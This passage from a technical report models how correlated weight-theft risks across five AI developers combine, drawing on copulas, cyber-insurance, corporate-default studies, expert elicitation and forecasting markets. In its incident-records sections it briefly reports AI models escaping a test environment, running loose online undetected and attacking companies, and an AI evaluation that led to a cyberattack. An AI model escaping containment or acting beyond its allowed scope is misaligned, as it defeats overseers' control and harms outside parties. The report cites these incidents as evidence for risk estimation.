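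The dependent models agree within 3 percentage points on the chance of at least one theft, but differ by a factor of more than 80 on the chance of losing all five assets. Their predictions diverge after the second theft. In the two-level model, a second theft gives the assessor almost no new information. In the shock model, the shock causes the loss of all five assets, and the probability that it has happened is roughly 50% after two thefts and about 90% after three.

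Tail dependence does not predict the order of the rows. The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, yet here it gives a higher chance of losing all five than the t copula, which does. With uncorrelated scores, the shared random number in the t copula can raise each developer's risk to at most 50%, whereas strong enough attackers can raise it close to 100% in the Gaussian model. Tail dependence describes what happens as the marginals approach zero, and the marginals here are 10%, which is far from that limit.

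### What attack data show

Insurers have the most practical interest in measuring such dependence. Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguish correlation within a firm, where several of its computers fail together, from correlation between firms. They judge insider attacks to be highly correlated within a firm but barely correlated between firms. In their companion paper, *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), they explain that correlation within a firm affects whether it wants insurance, while correlation between firms affects the premium an insurer charges.

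Correlation between failures within any one of the five developers should be counted in that developer's marginal probability. If A keeps three copies of its weights behind the same password, that affects A's own 10% risk. Only correlation between developers affects how the five marginal probabilities combine.

Böhme and Kataria estimated the correlation between firms using records from honeypots, decoy computers that imitate vulnerable machines and log the attacks they attract. They applied both a beta-binomial and a one-factor model and compared the two. They wanted a realistic range for the correlation, and their estimates were rough. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) adds that the 2006 study covered 35 sensors around the world and used a t copula to show positive dependence between the attack activity at different sensors.

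That is good evidence that a hidden factor exists, because busy periods for attackers show up in many places at once, but it is poor evidence for the size of r among AI developers. As Böhme and colleagues point out, the sensors recorded threats, not losses. A decoy has no security team and nothing worth stealing, so we can't tell from the data how often a wave of attacks gets through the defences of several firms. They also observe that treating threats as random suits opportunistic attackers better than those who select a target. Decoys mostly attract opportunistic attackers, while a theft of frontier weights would probably involve attackers who chose their target.

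Breach records have been of limited help. Awiszus and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Sun, Xu and Zhao fitted another kind of copula, the Gumbel, to hacking breaches. That copula links how often a firm is breached to how severe the breaches are. Weak security could explain both, and the result does not show whether two firms suffer breaches in the same year. An assessor who saw only "copula" and "breach data" might mistakenly use the study's parameter for dependence between firms.

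Peters and Eian had far more observations than anyone will have for AI developers. Their data covered 110,924 machines at 23 organisations over 12 weeks, or about 953,000 weekly records, of which 0.134% showed a security incident. They predicted incidents on individual machines well. They thought machines were unlikely to fail independently and proposed copulas as one way to combine the predictions, but left modelling how the dependence between machines changes to future work.

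### A cloud failure as a hidden factor

In a July 2026 study of cloud insurance, Lopez and Nkameni work without such estimates by modelling two regimes. In the standard regime, customers suffer isolated interruptions, and the correlation between two claims depends only on which cloud providers are involved. In the stressed regime, one provider fails and every customer that uses it suffers a loss.

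The stressed regime has its own hidden factor, the length of the outage. Lopez and Nkameni treat backup plans and recovery times as independent between customers, but all customers face the same outage. Their losses are therefore independent for a given outage length, but become dependent after averaging over possible lengths. A long outage is expensive for nearly every customer, just as strong attackers are dangerous for all five developers.

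The model is meant to help an insurer spread its customers across providers so that it can withstand both regimes, but it doesn't supply the figures that a joint estimate needs. Lopez and Nkameni assume the rule for correlations in the standard regime to simplify the calculation, rather than estimating it from claims. They also don't assign a probability to the stressed regime, because they consider it impossible to evaluate accurately for such catastrophes. That is reasonable for a stress test, which checks whether the insurer would survive. But an assessor who wants the chance that all five developers lose their weights has to estimate the probability of the stressed regime.

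### What the models add for five organisations

Hidden-factor models are most useful for large groups. Böhme and colleagues give the example of an insurer with 200 clients, each with a 20% chance of a $1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $40 million. If losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $5.7 million and a loss of $100 million is practically impossible. But if a newly discovered flaw in standard software accounts for 30% of the loss probability, the insurer faces a real risk of losing that much.

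A large group also makes the hidden factor easier to detect. With 200 developers all at either a 2% or an 18% annual risk of theft, a year would bring about four thefts or about 36, so anyone who could count them would know which level applied. With five developers, a year at 18% passes without a theft 37% of the time, and a year at 2% brings at least one 10% of the time. With so few developers, it would take years to identify the level even from a complete record of thefts, and longer to distinguish a beta-binomial model from a Gaussian copula.

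For a group of five, the models mainly provide consistency. The five marginals leave 26 of the 32 probabilities free, and a hidden-factor model fixes all of them with one or two extra parameters. It can't produce an impossible table of correlations, and it gives an updated estimate after each theft. But the data don't determine which model to use, so the estimated probability of losing all five depends on the shape of a curve that someone picked, perhaps because it was available in the software.

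With so few organisations, an assessor may do better to use a handful of levels with plain meanings, and then ask experts about each one directly. The worst level matters most. Suppose the assessor adds a 1% chance of exceptional attackers, who succeed against each developer with 90% probability, and lowers the 18% to 16.4% to keep every marginal at 10%. The chance of at least one theft falls only slightly, from 36.3% to 35.0%, but the chance of theft from all five rises from 0.009% to 0.6%. Nearly all of that 0.6% comes from the one year in a hundred with exceptional attackers.

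## Where figures for dependence come from

The figure of one year in a hundred is illustrative, like nearly every dependence figure given so far for AI developers. Assessors have very little data for a real estimate because nobody has confirmed a theft of frontier weights, there are only a few developers, and companies may not disclose incidents.

### What a record of zero thefts can show

The table shows the probability that none of the five developers loses its weights over three years, under four assumptions.

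| Assumption | No theft in three years | All five fail in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% each, independent | 20.6% | 0.001% |
| 10% each, half of it from a shock that hits all five | 38.1% | 5.0% |
| 10% each, always together | 72.9% | 10% |
| 2.1% each, independent | 72.9% | 0.0000004% |

If the assessor is sure of the 10%, the clean record favours dependence, because it is 3.5 times as likely if the developers always fail together as if they fail independently. But no number of clean years could distinguish between the bottom two rows, which describe risky developers that always fail together and much safer developers that fail independently. The probability of losing all five models differs between these two rows by a factor of about 25 million.

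Better data would take a long time to collect. If a shock that hits all five has a 5% chance of occurring each year, it takes 14 years for the chance of having seen one to pass 50%.

### Incident records and what they leave out

The public record may understate how often thefts coincide. Suppose developers A and B each have their weights stolen in 10% of years, and both do in 5%. If each theft has an independent 30% chance of becoming public, the public learns of a theft at each developer in 3% of years and of thefts at both in 0.45%. Among years with a publicly known theft at A, only 15% also have a publicly known theft at B, whereas B is actually robbed in 50% of the years when A is.

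Disclosure can also make independent thefts look dependent. Suppose each developer independently loses its weights in 10% of years, so both lose them in 1% of years, but one investigation uncovers both thefts or neither. With the same 30% disclosure rate, each developer has a disclosed theft in 3% of years, and both do in 0.3% of years. That is more than three times the 0.09% expected if the disclosed thefts were independent.

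Reporting laws may not fill the gaps. LawAI, a legal research organisation, examined a 2026 incident in which an AI evaluation led to a cyberattack on a real company. One condition for mandatory reporting was that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI thought this condition was the hardest to meet, because the incident caused limited monetary harm and no physical injury.

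Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. This was a containment failure rather than a theft of weights, but it shows that even a leading developer can fail to notice a serious incident for days.

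Near misses, such as intrusions that stop short of the weights, are more common than thefts and so give an assessor more to count. But a record of intrusions does not show how often intrusions at two developers would both end in theft. Suppose developers A and B each suffer an intrusion in 40% of years, both do in 30%, and a quarter of intrusions end in theft. Each developer's risk of theft is then 10% a year. If the outcomes of the two intrusions are independent, both developers lose their weights in 1.9% of years. If an intruder who can steal the weights from one can always steal them from the other, the figure is 7.5%.

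### Counting one supplier event

The OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other companies, and compromised data belonging to another company's customer. An assessor could count this as one event or count each victim separately, and the choice affects how much evidence there appears to be.

Suppose the five developers suffer five thefts in ten years, or 50 developer-years. The estimated annual risk for each developer is 10%. If the thefts were unrelated, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 22%. If one supplier breach caused all five, and the developers only ever fail together, the record amounts to one event in ten years. The estimate is still 10%, but the interval runs from 0.3% to 45%.

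Between those extremes, a standard formula gives the number of independent observations that would estimate the average risk equally well. For n developers observed for y years, with correlation ρ between every pair in the same year and independent years, it is:

ny / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.07, the 50 developer-years are worth about 39 independent ones. With 0.44, they are worth 18.

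The safest practice is to record each event once, listing which developers used the supplier, which the intruder reached and which lost the asset. From that list an assessor can calculate each developer's risk, the number of victims per event and the share of exposed developers that escaped. The compromises of Trivy, LiteLLM and Mercor belong in one entry because each apparently led to the next. Recording them as separate failures would overstate how often supplier failures begin.

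### What a map of shared suppliers measures

A map of suppliers shows which developers one compromise could reach, but not how likely the compromise is or whether it would give a thief access to the weights.

For example, developers A and B might each have ten suppliers and a 10% annual risk of theft. Suppose they share eight suppliers, each with a 0.01% annual chance of a failure that exposes both developers' weights. Both developers then lose their weights in about 1.1% of years, barely more than the 1% expected if the thefts were independent. If they instead share only one supplier, but it has a 3% annual chance of such a failure, both lose their weights in 3.5% of years. An assessor who used the proportion of shared suppliers as a correlation would wrongly rate the first case as having the higher joint risk.

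Maps are more useful for deciding which common causes to include. If no supplier with access to weights serves all five developers, a single supplier failure can't expose all five directly, and the assessor can set that shock to zero. Even this conclusion depends on tracing the chain of suppliers far enough. A client of Mercor would have listed Mercor as a supplier, but might not have known about LiteLLM, let alone the scanner that LiteLLM's developers used.

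### A test on company defaults

Researchers who study corporate defaults have far more failures to work with, and they have also found dependence hard to measure. Defaults, in which companies fail to pay their debts, tend to come in waves, partly because a recession weakens many companies at once. Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007), in *Common Failings*, asked whether such observable conditions explain all of the clustering, that is, whether defaults are conditionally independent once those conditions are known.

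The data covered 2,770 US companies outside finance, of which 495 defaulted between January 1979 and October 2004. Each company's estimated default rate for each month was based on how far its assets exceeded its debts (adjusted for volatility), its stock return over the past year, the return of the whole stock market, and short-term interest rates.

They then divided the 25 years into periods of unequal length, each with the same expected number of defaults. A period with ten expected defaults would be short in a recession and long in a boom. If the four measures captured everything the companies had in common, the number of defaults per period would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. Extra clustering would make the variance larger.

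| Expected defaults per period | Number of periods | Variance if conditionally independent | Observed variance | Average in the worst quarter of periods, if conditionally independent | Observed average in the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 230 | 2.04 | 2.92 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| About 6 | 77 | 6.04 | 10.37 | 8.95 | 9.96 |
| About 10 | 46 | 10.03 | 20.07 | 13.71 | 16.08 |

The variance test rejected the model at all five period lengths tested. If the model were right, excess variance that large would have less than a one in a thousand chance of occurring. The model did much better on the average, predicting 470.6 defaults in total when 495 occurred. A model can therefore get the number of failures roughly right and still badly understate how much they cluster.

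Das and colleagues tested two assumptions together, so their result could mean that defaults are not conditionally independent or that the estimated default rates are wrong. Adding industrial production to the model reduced the excess only slightly.

### Which correlation to borrow

To measure the remaining clustering, Das and colleagues calculated the correlation that a Gaussian copula would need on top of the estimated default rates, and got 1% to 4%. For comparison, they cite earlier estimates of 14.4% between companies in different sectors and 19.7% within a sector, but those figures include the effect of shared economic conditions.

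If five developers each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 0.003% with a copula correlation of 4%, 0.022% with 14.4%, and 0.045% with 19.7%. The 4% correlation is appropriate only if the assessor has already adjusted each developer's risk for the conditions they share, as the default model does every month. A fixed 10% risk for each developer doesn't include that adjustment, so the two larger correlations are a closer match. They are still imperfect, because they come from data on companies that nobody was trying to rob.

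### The dispute over what causes the clustering

*Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2009) explained the excess with a hidden factor that changes over time. The average default rate was about twice as high, or more, when this factor was at its highest than when it was at its lowest. Leaving the factor out made estimates of extreme losses too low by a factor of about ten.

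For the 1,813 companies in the data at the start of 1998, the model gave a 5% chance of more than 216 defaults over the next five years. The actual number was 195, high but within the model's range. A model without the hidden factor would have given a negligible chance of that many defaults.

Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in corporate defaults*, applied the same test to almost the same defaults but estimated the default rates differently, and could not reject conditional independence. They also argued that the test has little power to detect spread. For example, if one default weakens another company's finances, the model already treats the weaker finances as an ordinary risk factor. They ran a separate test for this kind of spread and found none. Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, found strong evidence of spread even after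 allowing for observed and hidden factors.

Researchers have not settled, even with hundreds of defaults over several decades, whether the clustering comes from hidden factors, from spread or partly from a poor model of individual risk, so a handful of thefts won't settle it for AI developers. The default research does give assessors a reason to include a hidden factor even after they have listed every common cause they can think of, because leaving it out makes the worst outcomes look too unlikely.

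Cybersecurity data have a similar limit. The nearly one million records that Peters and Eian used cover only 12 weeks, so they provide only 12 observations for estimating how organisations' risks move together from week to week. The weekly share of machines with an incident ranged from 0.06% to 0.27%, and this variation might reflect a shared factor or a bad week at one large organisation.

### Asking experts about dependence

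Without data, estimates of dependence have to come from people. Clemen and Reilly (1999) acknowledged that expecting experts to assess correlations reliably "may appear to be a tall order". Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of asking in two experiments. Asking directly for a correlation gave the most accurate answers. Participants also found it easier than the alternatives, and it didn't produce mathematically impossible answers.

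*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field, describes experiments comparing six methods of asking people to judge dependence. MBA students with some statistical training judged how pairs such as height and weight, or a stock and a stock index, were related. Asking for a conditional probability ranked fourth for accuracy and among the worst for consistency. Asking for the probability of two things together was the least accurate.

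These results are awkward for a joint estimate of theft, because a conditional probability is easier to interpret than a correlation when the events are rare. But the students were judging continuous quantities such as height. If two developers have risks of 2% and 20%, the correlation can't be higher than 0.29, so an expert who answered 0.5 would be giving an impossible value.

A table of joint probabilities may prevent much of the inconsistency in experts' conditional probabilities. Werner and colleagues describe a 1983 study by Moskowitz and Sarin, whose participants also gave inconsistent conditional probabilities but did much better with such a table in front of them. An assessor could ask an expert how likely developer B is to lose its weights given a theft at developer A, fill in a table with the chances that both, only A, only B or neither loses its weights, and let the expert revise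 the answer.

Another option is a verbal scale. In 1983 Swain and Guttmann published one for estimating how likely a worker is to make a second error after a first. The analyst chooses a level of dependence, which sets a number K, and calculates:

P(B fails, given that A has failed) = (1 + K × P(B fails)) / (K + 1)

Applied to two developers at 10%, it gives these figures:

| Level of dependence | K | B fails, given that A has failed | Both fail | Correlation |
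|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Infinite | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| Low | 19 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 0.05 |
| Medium | 6 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| High | 1 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.5 |
| Complete | 0 | 100% | 10% | 1 |

The formula always gives a possible answer when the two risks are equal. Its weakness is that each verbal rating of dependence has a fixed value of K, which Swain and Guttmann chose for human errors. There is no evidence that what a security expert calls "medium" dependence between two companies corresponds to 22.9%.

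Asking experts directly for the probability that at least one developer fails, or that all five do, is riskier. Werner and colleagues report that people tend to underestimate the probability of "or" events and overestimate that of "and" events. This bias alone could lead an expert to give a low probability that at least one fails and a high probability that all five do, which would look like a belief in positive dependence.

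### Choosing and combining experts

Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging correlations from several experts or several methods improves accuracy, though each added expert or method helps less than the last. Choosing the experts is harder, because people who judge single quantities well may not judge dependence well. In one rainfall study that Werner and colleagues describe, the best judges of the first were not the best judges of the second. A good record of forecasting individual breaches may therefore be a poor guide to how well someone can judge how breaches coincide.

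Werner and colleagues found 53 published case studies in which analysts asked experts about dependence. In more than a third, the analysts didn't explain how they combined the answers, and in over a fifth they used fewer than five experts.

Experts may also agree because they have the same sources. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann ran experiments on how people handle such overlap. Participants estimated an unknown number from computer-generated signals. One group saw four separate signals. The other saw one signal and three reports, each of which averaged that signal with one of the other three. The second group could work out the original signals, so both groups had the same information. But many people in the second group treated the overlapping reports as separate evidence, which Enke and Zimmermann call correlation neglect.

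Suppose the signals are 20, 10, 10 and 10, which average 12.5. The second group sees 20, 15, 15 and 15, where each 15 is the average of 20 and 10. Someone who averages these numbers gets 16.25, which gives the first signal 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. Similarly, if nine security experts base their answers on the same RAND report, an assessor who treats them as nine separate analyses will be too confident. However, the experiment concerns overlapping evidence, so it doesn't show that experts underestimate how often thefts coincide.

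### How one study of AI-assisted attacks combined its inputs

The most detailed recent example of expert judgement in this area is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), a report on how AI helps cybercriminals and state hackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine types of attack, estimating for each the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage.

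Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part. They considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each input, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and gave a second set. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of AI ability.

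An attack in the model succeeds only if every step does. Murray and colleagues therefore asked for the chance of each step given success at the previous one, then multiplied the answers. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting into a network and, once in, an 80% chance of reaching the data, the attack has a 40% chance of success. Multiplying unconditional chances of 50% for each step would treat the steps as independent and give 25%. The method is exact as long as success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones.

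In each run of the simulation, they also picked one expert at random and drew every input from that expert's answers. Suppose one expert gives both steps of an attack a 10% chance of success and another gives both 50%. Using one expert at a time gives the attack an average chance of success of 13%, halfway between 1% (10% × 10%) and 25% (50% × 50%). Averaging each step across the experts first would give 30% × 30%, or 9%, because it would ignore that the expert who is pessimistic about one step is also pessimistic about the other.

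The same procedure would work for the five developers. Suppose one expert puts every developer's risk at 2%, another puts it at 18%, and both consider thefts independent. Keeping their answers separate reproduces the earlier example with weak and strong attackers, and the chance of at least one theft is 36.3% instead of 41.0%. The dependence comes entirely from the experts' disagreement.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model playing five different experts. On the scenario that the human experts had also considered, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Its estimates also varied less than the humans' did. Five characters played by one model are likely to share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

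Murray and colleagues' report can't supply a dependence figure for developers because it estimates total expected damage, which doesn't depend on whether attacks succeed together. In one scenario, a criminal prepares a single phishing campaign against hundreds of targets. The researchers assumed that this preparation always succeeds and modelled each attack from there. This is a sensible shortcut for estimating expected damage, but a joint estimate would need to include the preparation, because its quality affects every target at once. The researchers also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

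### Forecasts of a disclosed theft

Forecasting markets offer figures for the group directly. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions, and the price serves as a probability. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights...* covers Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It resolves yes if any of the four discloses before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes someone stole the weights of one of its proprietary models. On 9 May 2026 the price was 41%, which matches the 41% for five developers at 10% a year only by coincidence.

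That price covered the remaining 236 days of 2026. At a constant rate, if no disclosure had happened by 5 December, the chance of one in the rest of the year would be only about 6%. The price was also easy to move. One automated trader, whose estimate was 18%, lowered it from 43.3% to 39.6% by betting 78 units of play money.

The market is about disclosure, so an assessor estimating the chance of theft has to adjust for thefts that stay secret. Suppose the public hears of only 30% of thefts in time. If at most one of the four developers could suffer a theft, the market's 41% chance of disclosure would require an impossible 137% chance of theft. If thefts and disclosures were independent across the four, each developer would need a 41% chance of theft in under eight months. Either the traders expected developers to disclose most thefts, or the price was too high.

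Other markets add further conditions. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* requires both a confirmed theft from a large developer and a credible public attribution to Russia before 2030, so a theft by a Russian group that nobody identified would not count. Its probability was 50% in December 2025, but this may mean very little because only three people had traded.

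### Checking a group forecast against single forecasts

A group forecast is more informative alongside a forecast for each developer, provided that all of them use the same definition and deadline. The Boole–Fréchet bounds then put the group figure between the highest single forecast and the sum of all the single forecasts. Dividing that sum by the group figure gives the average number of developers that disclose a theft when at least one does. The table compares the 41% with illustrative forecasts that are equal for all four developers.

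| Forecast for each developer | Sum | What a group forecast of 41% implies | Average number that disclose, if any do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | Impossible, because 41% exceeds the sum | – |
| 10.25% | 41% | Two never disclose in the same period | 1.0 |
| 12.4% | 49% | Consistent with independence | 1.2 |
| 20% | 80% | Positive dependence | 2.0 |
| 41% | 164% | All four disclose or none do | 4.0 |
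| 45% | 180% | Impossible, because 41% is below a single forecast | – |

If no level of dependence between developers could make the forecasts consistent, at least one forecast is wrong. Even consistent forecasts don't determine the probability that all the developers fail. For example, if each of four developers has a 20% chance of disclosing a theft, and there is a 41% chance that at least one does, the chance that all four do could be anything from 0% to 13%.

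Asking forecasters whether two or more of the four will also disclose would narrow that range considerably. If they put the chance of two or more at 30%, the chance that all four disclose would be at most 4.5%. If they put it at 15%, the chance for all four would be between 9% and 12%. The lower forecast implies a higher chance for all four because the same expected number of disclosures has to come from fewer events, each involving more organisations.

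## A joint estimate worked through for five developers

Where no such forecasts exist, an assessor has to build the joint estimate from judgements about the attackers, the suppliers and each developer's defences. The example below does this for five developers over one year. Its inputs are invented for illustration and chosen to put each developer's marginal probability near 10%.

| Invented input | Weak attackers (70% chance) | Strong attackers (30% chance) |
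|---|---|---|
| A thief compromises the supplier that A, B and C share, and takes the weights of all three | 1% | 10% |
| Separate theft from A, and likewise from B and from C | 2% | 15% |
| Separate theft from D, and likewise from E | 4% | 25% |

The example includes a common cause (the supplier) and a hidden factor (the attackers' strength). It assumes the routes are conditionally independent given the attackers' strength.

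*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for estimates of this kind. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. Here, the attackers' strength affects whether they succeed through the supplier and the separate routes, which determines which developers lose their weights. A realistic network would need many more variables.

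### From routes to marginals

A avoids theft only if the supplier isn't breached and no thief succeeds by a separate route. Its risk is therefore 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%, if attackers are weak, and 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5%, if they are strong. Weighting these by 70% and 30% gives a marginal probability of 9.1%, which also applies to B and C. D and E don't use the supplier, so their marginal probability is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 25%, or 10.3%.

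*Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) models a company's risk in much the same way, combining direct attacks with attacks that pass through its suppliers. It also includes the probability that an attack on a supplier reaches the client. The example sets that probability to 100%, an assumption tested below.

### The joint estimate

Nobody loses their weights if the supplier holds and all five separate routes fail:

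- Weak attackers: 0.99 × 0.98³ × 0.96² = 85.9%
- Strong attackers: 0.90 × 0.85³ × 0.75² = 31.1%

Each line includes the supplier's factor only once, although three developers rely on that supplier. The weighted average probability of no failure is 69.4%, so the probability of at least one failure is 30.6%.

All five lose their weights if A, B and C all do, through the supplier or separately, and D and E do too:

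- Weak attackers: (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02³) × 0.04² = 0.0016%
- Strong attackers: (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15³) × 0.25² = 0.64%

The weighted average is 0.19%. Almost all of it comes from the case where attackers are strong, a supplier is compromised, and separate thefts occur at D and E. That case has a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.25, which also rounds to 0.19%.

| | Lowest possible with these marginals | Independent | Worked model | Highest possible with these marginals |
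|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one theft | 10.3% | 39.6% | 30.6% | 48.0% |
| All five | 0% | 0.0008% | 0.19% | 9.1% |

Assuming independence overstates the chance of at least one theft by 9 percentage points and understates the chance of five thefts by a factor of about 240. The chance of two or more thefts is 10.7% in the model and 7.6% under independence.

The assessor can check the arithmetic by calculating the expected number of thefts in two ways. The five marginal probabilities add up to 0.48. The model gives a 19.8% chance of exactly one theft, 5.7% of two, 3.5% of three, 1.3% of four and 0.19% of five. Multiplying each probability by its number of thefts and adding the results also gives 0.48. A different total would mean that the assessor had lost or double-counted some risk.

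To find out how much each source of dependence contributes, an assessor can remove one at a time and keep the marginals fixed.

| Source of dependence | At least one theft | All five |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39.6% | 0.0008% |
| Shared supplier only | 34.9% | 0.039% |
| Attackers' strength only | 33.5% | 0.024% |
| Both | 30.6% | 0.19% |

The supplier alone multiplies the chance of five thefts by about 50, and the attackers' strength alone multiplies it by about 30. Together they multiply it by 240, so an estimate that includes only one of them would still be too low by a factor of five to eight.

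### Updating on news of a theft

Suppose the assessor learns that D's weights have been stolen. Strong attackers account for 7.5 percentage points of D's 10.3% theft probability, so the probability that attackers are strong rises from 30% to 73%. A's theft probability then rises from 9.1% to 17.9% (0.73 × 23.5% + 0.27 × 2.98%). D and A have no supplier in common, so the whole increase comes from the higher probability that attackers are strong.

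A theft at B is much worse news for A. It raises the probability that attackers are strong to 77% and the probability that someone has compromised the supplier from 3.7% to 40%. A's own probability of theft rises to 47%. Most of that is the chance that A has already lost its weights without knowing it, because a thief who used the supplier would have taken A's weights along with B's.

Investigating the supplier would resolve most of the remaining uncertainty. If the investigation finds a compromise, A's probability is 100% under the model's assumptions. If it rules one out, A's probability falls to 11.7%, which is still above the original 9.1% because the attackers are probably strong. It is therefore more urgent for A to learn how the thief got into B than to learn that the theft happened.

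Banking researchers applied the same kind of conditional probability to the 2008 financial crisis. In *Banking Stability Measures*, Segoviano and Goodhart (2009) estimated each bank's probability of distress from the price of insurance against its default, then estimated a joint distribution. For 12 September 2008, the last trading day before the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, they estimated that if Lehman became distressed, the chance of distress was 88% for Washington Mutual, 43% for the insurer AIG and 27% for Wachovia. The chance that at least one other institution would also become distressed was 97%.

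Segoviano and Goodhart warn that conditional probabilities don't imply causation. They found that if a European bank was in distress, an American bank had, on average, an over 30% chance of distress, while a European bank had only a 7% chance if an American one was in distress. They suggest that a European default would have been a sign of more general trouble. The worked model has a milder asymmetry. The chance of a theft at D is 20.2% given a theft at A, and the chance of a theft at A is 17.9% given a theft at D, although neither theft affects the other developer.

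### Separate suppliers or a safer shared one

A, B and C could each move to a different supplier, or all three could stay with the shared one and pay to make it safer. Suppose the three separate suppliers are each as risky as the present one and fail independently once the attackers' strength is known. Suppose also that the improvements halve the shared supplier's risk, to 0.5% with weak attackers and 5% with strong ones.

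| | Marginal for A, B and C | At least one theft | Two or more | Three or more | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared supplier, as now | 9.1% | 30.6% | 10.7% | 5.0% | 0.19% |
| Three separate suppliers | 9.1% | 33.5% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 0.024% |
| Shared supplier, risk halved | 7.5% | 29.7% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 0.10% |

Separate suppliers give a thief three chances instead of one. If attackers are strong, the probability that at least one supplier is compromised rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, but each compromise yields the weights of one developer instead of three. Halving the shared supplier's risk prevents some thefts altogether, so it lowers every figure in its row.

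If the harm comes from the first theft, separating the suppliers increases the risk, while securing the shared supplier reduces it slightly. If the harm comes from losing the last safe model, separation is the stronger remedy because it cuts the chance of that loss by a factor of eight. Securing the shared supplier would achieve the same reduction only if it lowered the supplier's risk about tenfold.

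When both harms matter, the best choice depends on their relative size. Suppose the first theft causes one unit of harm, the loss of all five causes a larger additional harm, and the remedies cost the same. Separation is then better than leaving things as they are only if the additional harm exceeds about 17 units, and better than halving the supplier's risk only if it exceeds about 50.

The developers' own interests favour securing the supplier. Separation leaves the risk to A, B and C at 9.1% each, so none of them has a reason to pay for it. Halving the supplier's risk lowers each one's risk by 1.6 percentage points. *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, 2021) describes a similar problem for financial firms, which may not find it worthwhile to pay for a back-up cloud provider even when the system as a whole would benefit.

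Their model of outages also shows that groups of firms can face very different joint risks even when each firm's own risk is the same. They compared 20 firms that run their own systems with 20 that rely on a few cloud providers. They estimate that each firm is down about 0.23% of the time in either case, but that three firms are about a thousand times more likely to be down together for two hours or more if they use the cloud. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it assumes that firms running their own systems fail independently.

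In that model, back-up providers reduce the risk of a joint outage to roughly what it would be without the cloud. Using back-up providers for model weights would increase the risk of theft, as in the earlier example of two cloud hosts. Asensio and colleagues also found that faster repairs can reduce joint outages more than fewer incidents do, but this doesn't apply to theft, which can't be repaired.

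### Are the separate suppliers really separate?

Three suppliers might buy from the same company or run the same software. In 2021 a fire destroyed a data centre operated by the French cloud company OVHcloud. Lopez and Nkameni note that some customers also lost their backups, which were in the same building. A customer's contract might have listed a service and a backup without showing that one fire could destroy both.

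*Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (2024) analyses a firm that chooses how many suppliers to use. When suppliers' failures are correlated, the firm has more reason to diversify, but diversifying helps less. If suppliers always fail together, the firm buys from only one.

Suppose half of each separate supplier's risk comes from one upstream company that serves all three. The all-fail probability is then 0.11% instead of 0.024%, so separation lowers it no more than halving the shared supplier's risk would. Separation also leaves the at-least-one probability higher, at 32.1% compared with 29.7% for halving the shared supplier's risk. An assessor should therefore trace the new suppliers' own suppliers before assuming that separation greatly reduces the all-fail probability.

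### If size changes a supplier's risk

The comparison assumed that small suppliers are as safe as large ones, but a large supplier may be able to afford better security. If moving to smaller suppliers doubled the risk at each, the at-least-one probability would rise to 37.5%, but the all-fail probability would be 0.061%, a third of the present figure. Each small supplier would have to be nearly four times as risky as the shared one before separation stopped reducing the all-fail probability.

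Larger suppliers may also attract more attacks. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, compare a large provider that stops 99.9% of attacks with a small firm that stops 75%. If the small firm would face one attack on its own, joining the provider makes it safer as long as the provider faces no more than 287 attacks. Beyond that, the provider's chance of stopping every attack, which is 0.999ⁿ for n attacks, drops below 75%.

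That threshold is for one firm. Suppose three such firms would each face one attack, and a successful attack on the provider exposes all three. If the attacks on the firms are independent, the chance that at least one firm is breached is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, and the chance that all three are is 1.6%. Sharing the provider lowers the first chance if the provider faces up to 862 attacks, but lowers the second only if it faces up to 15. With 100 attacks, each firm would be right to join the provider to reduce its own risk, but if all three joined, a breach of all three would be six times as likely.

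Size doesn't guarantee better security either. Geer and colleagues cite data from 300 enterprises in which large firms took 157 days longer than small ones, at the median, to fix three-quarters of the flaws that attackers had not yet exploited.

A formula from Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, gives the point at which a shared supplier becomes the better target. They assume that a thief's gain from the supplier grows with the number of its clients, while the gain from a single separate target stays fixed. With everything in money, the thief prefers the supplier once its number of clients exceeds:

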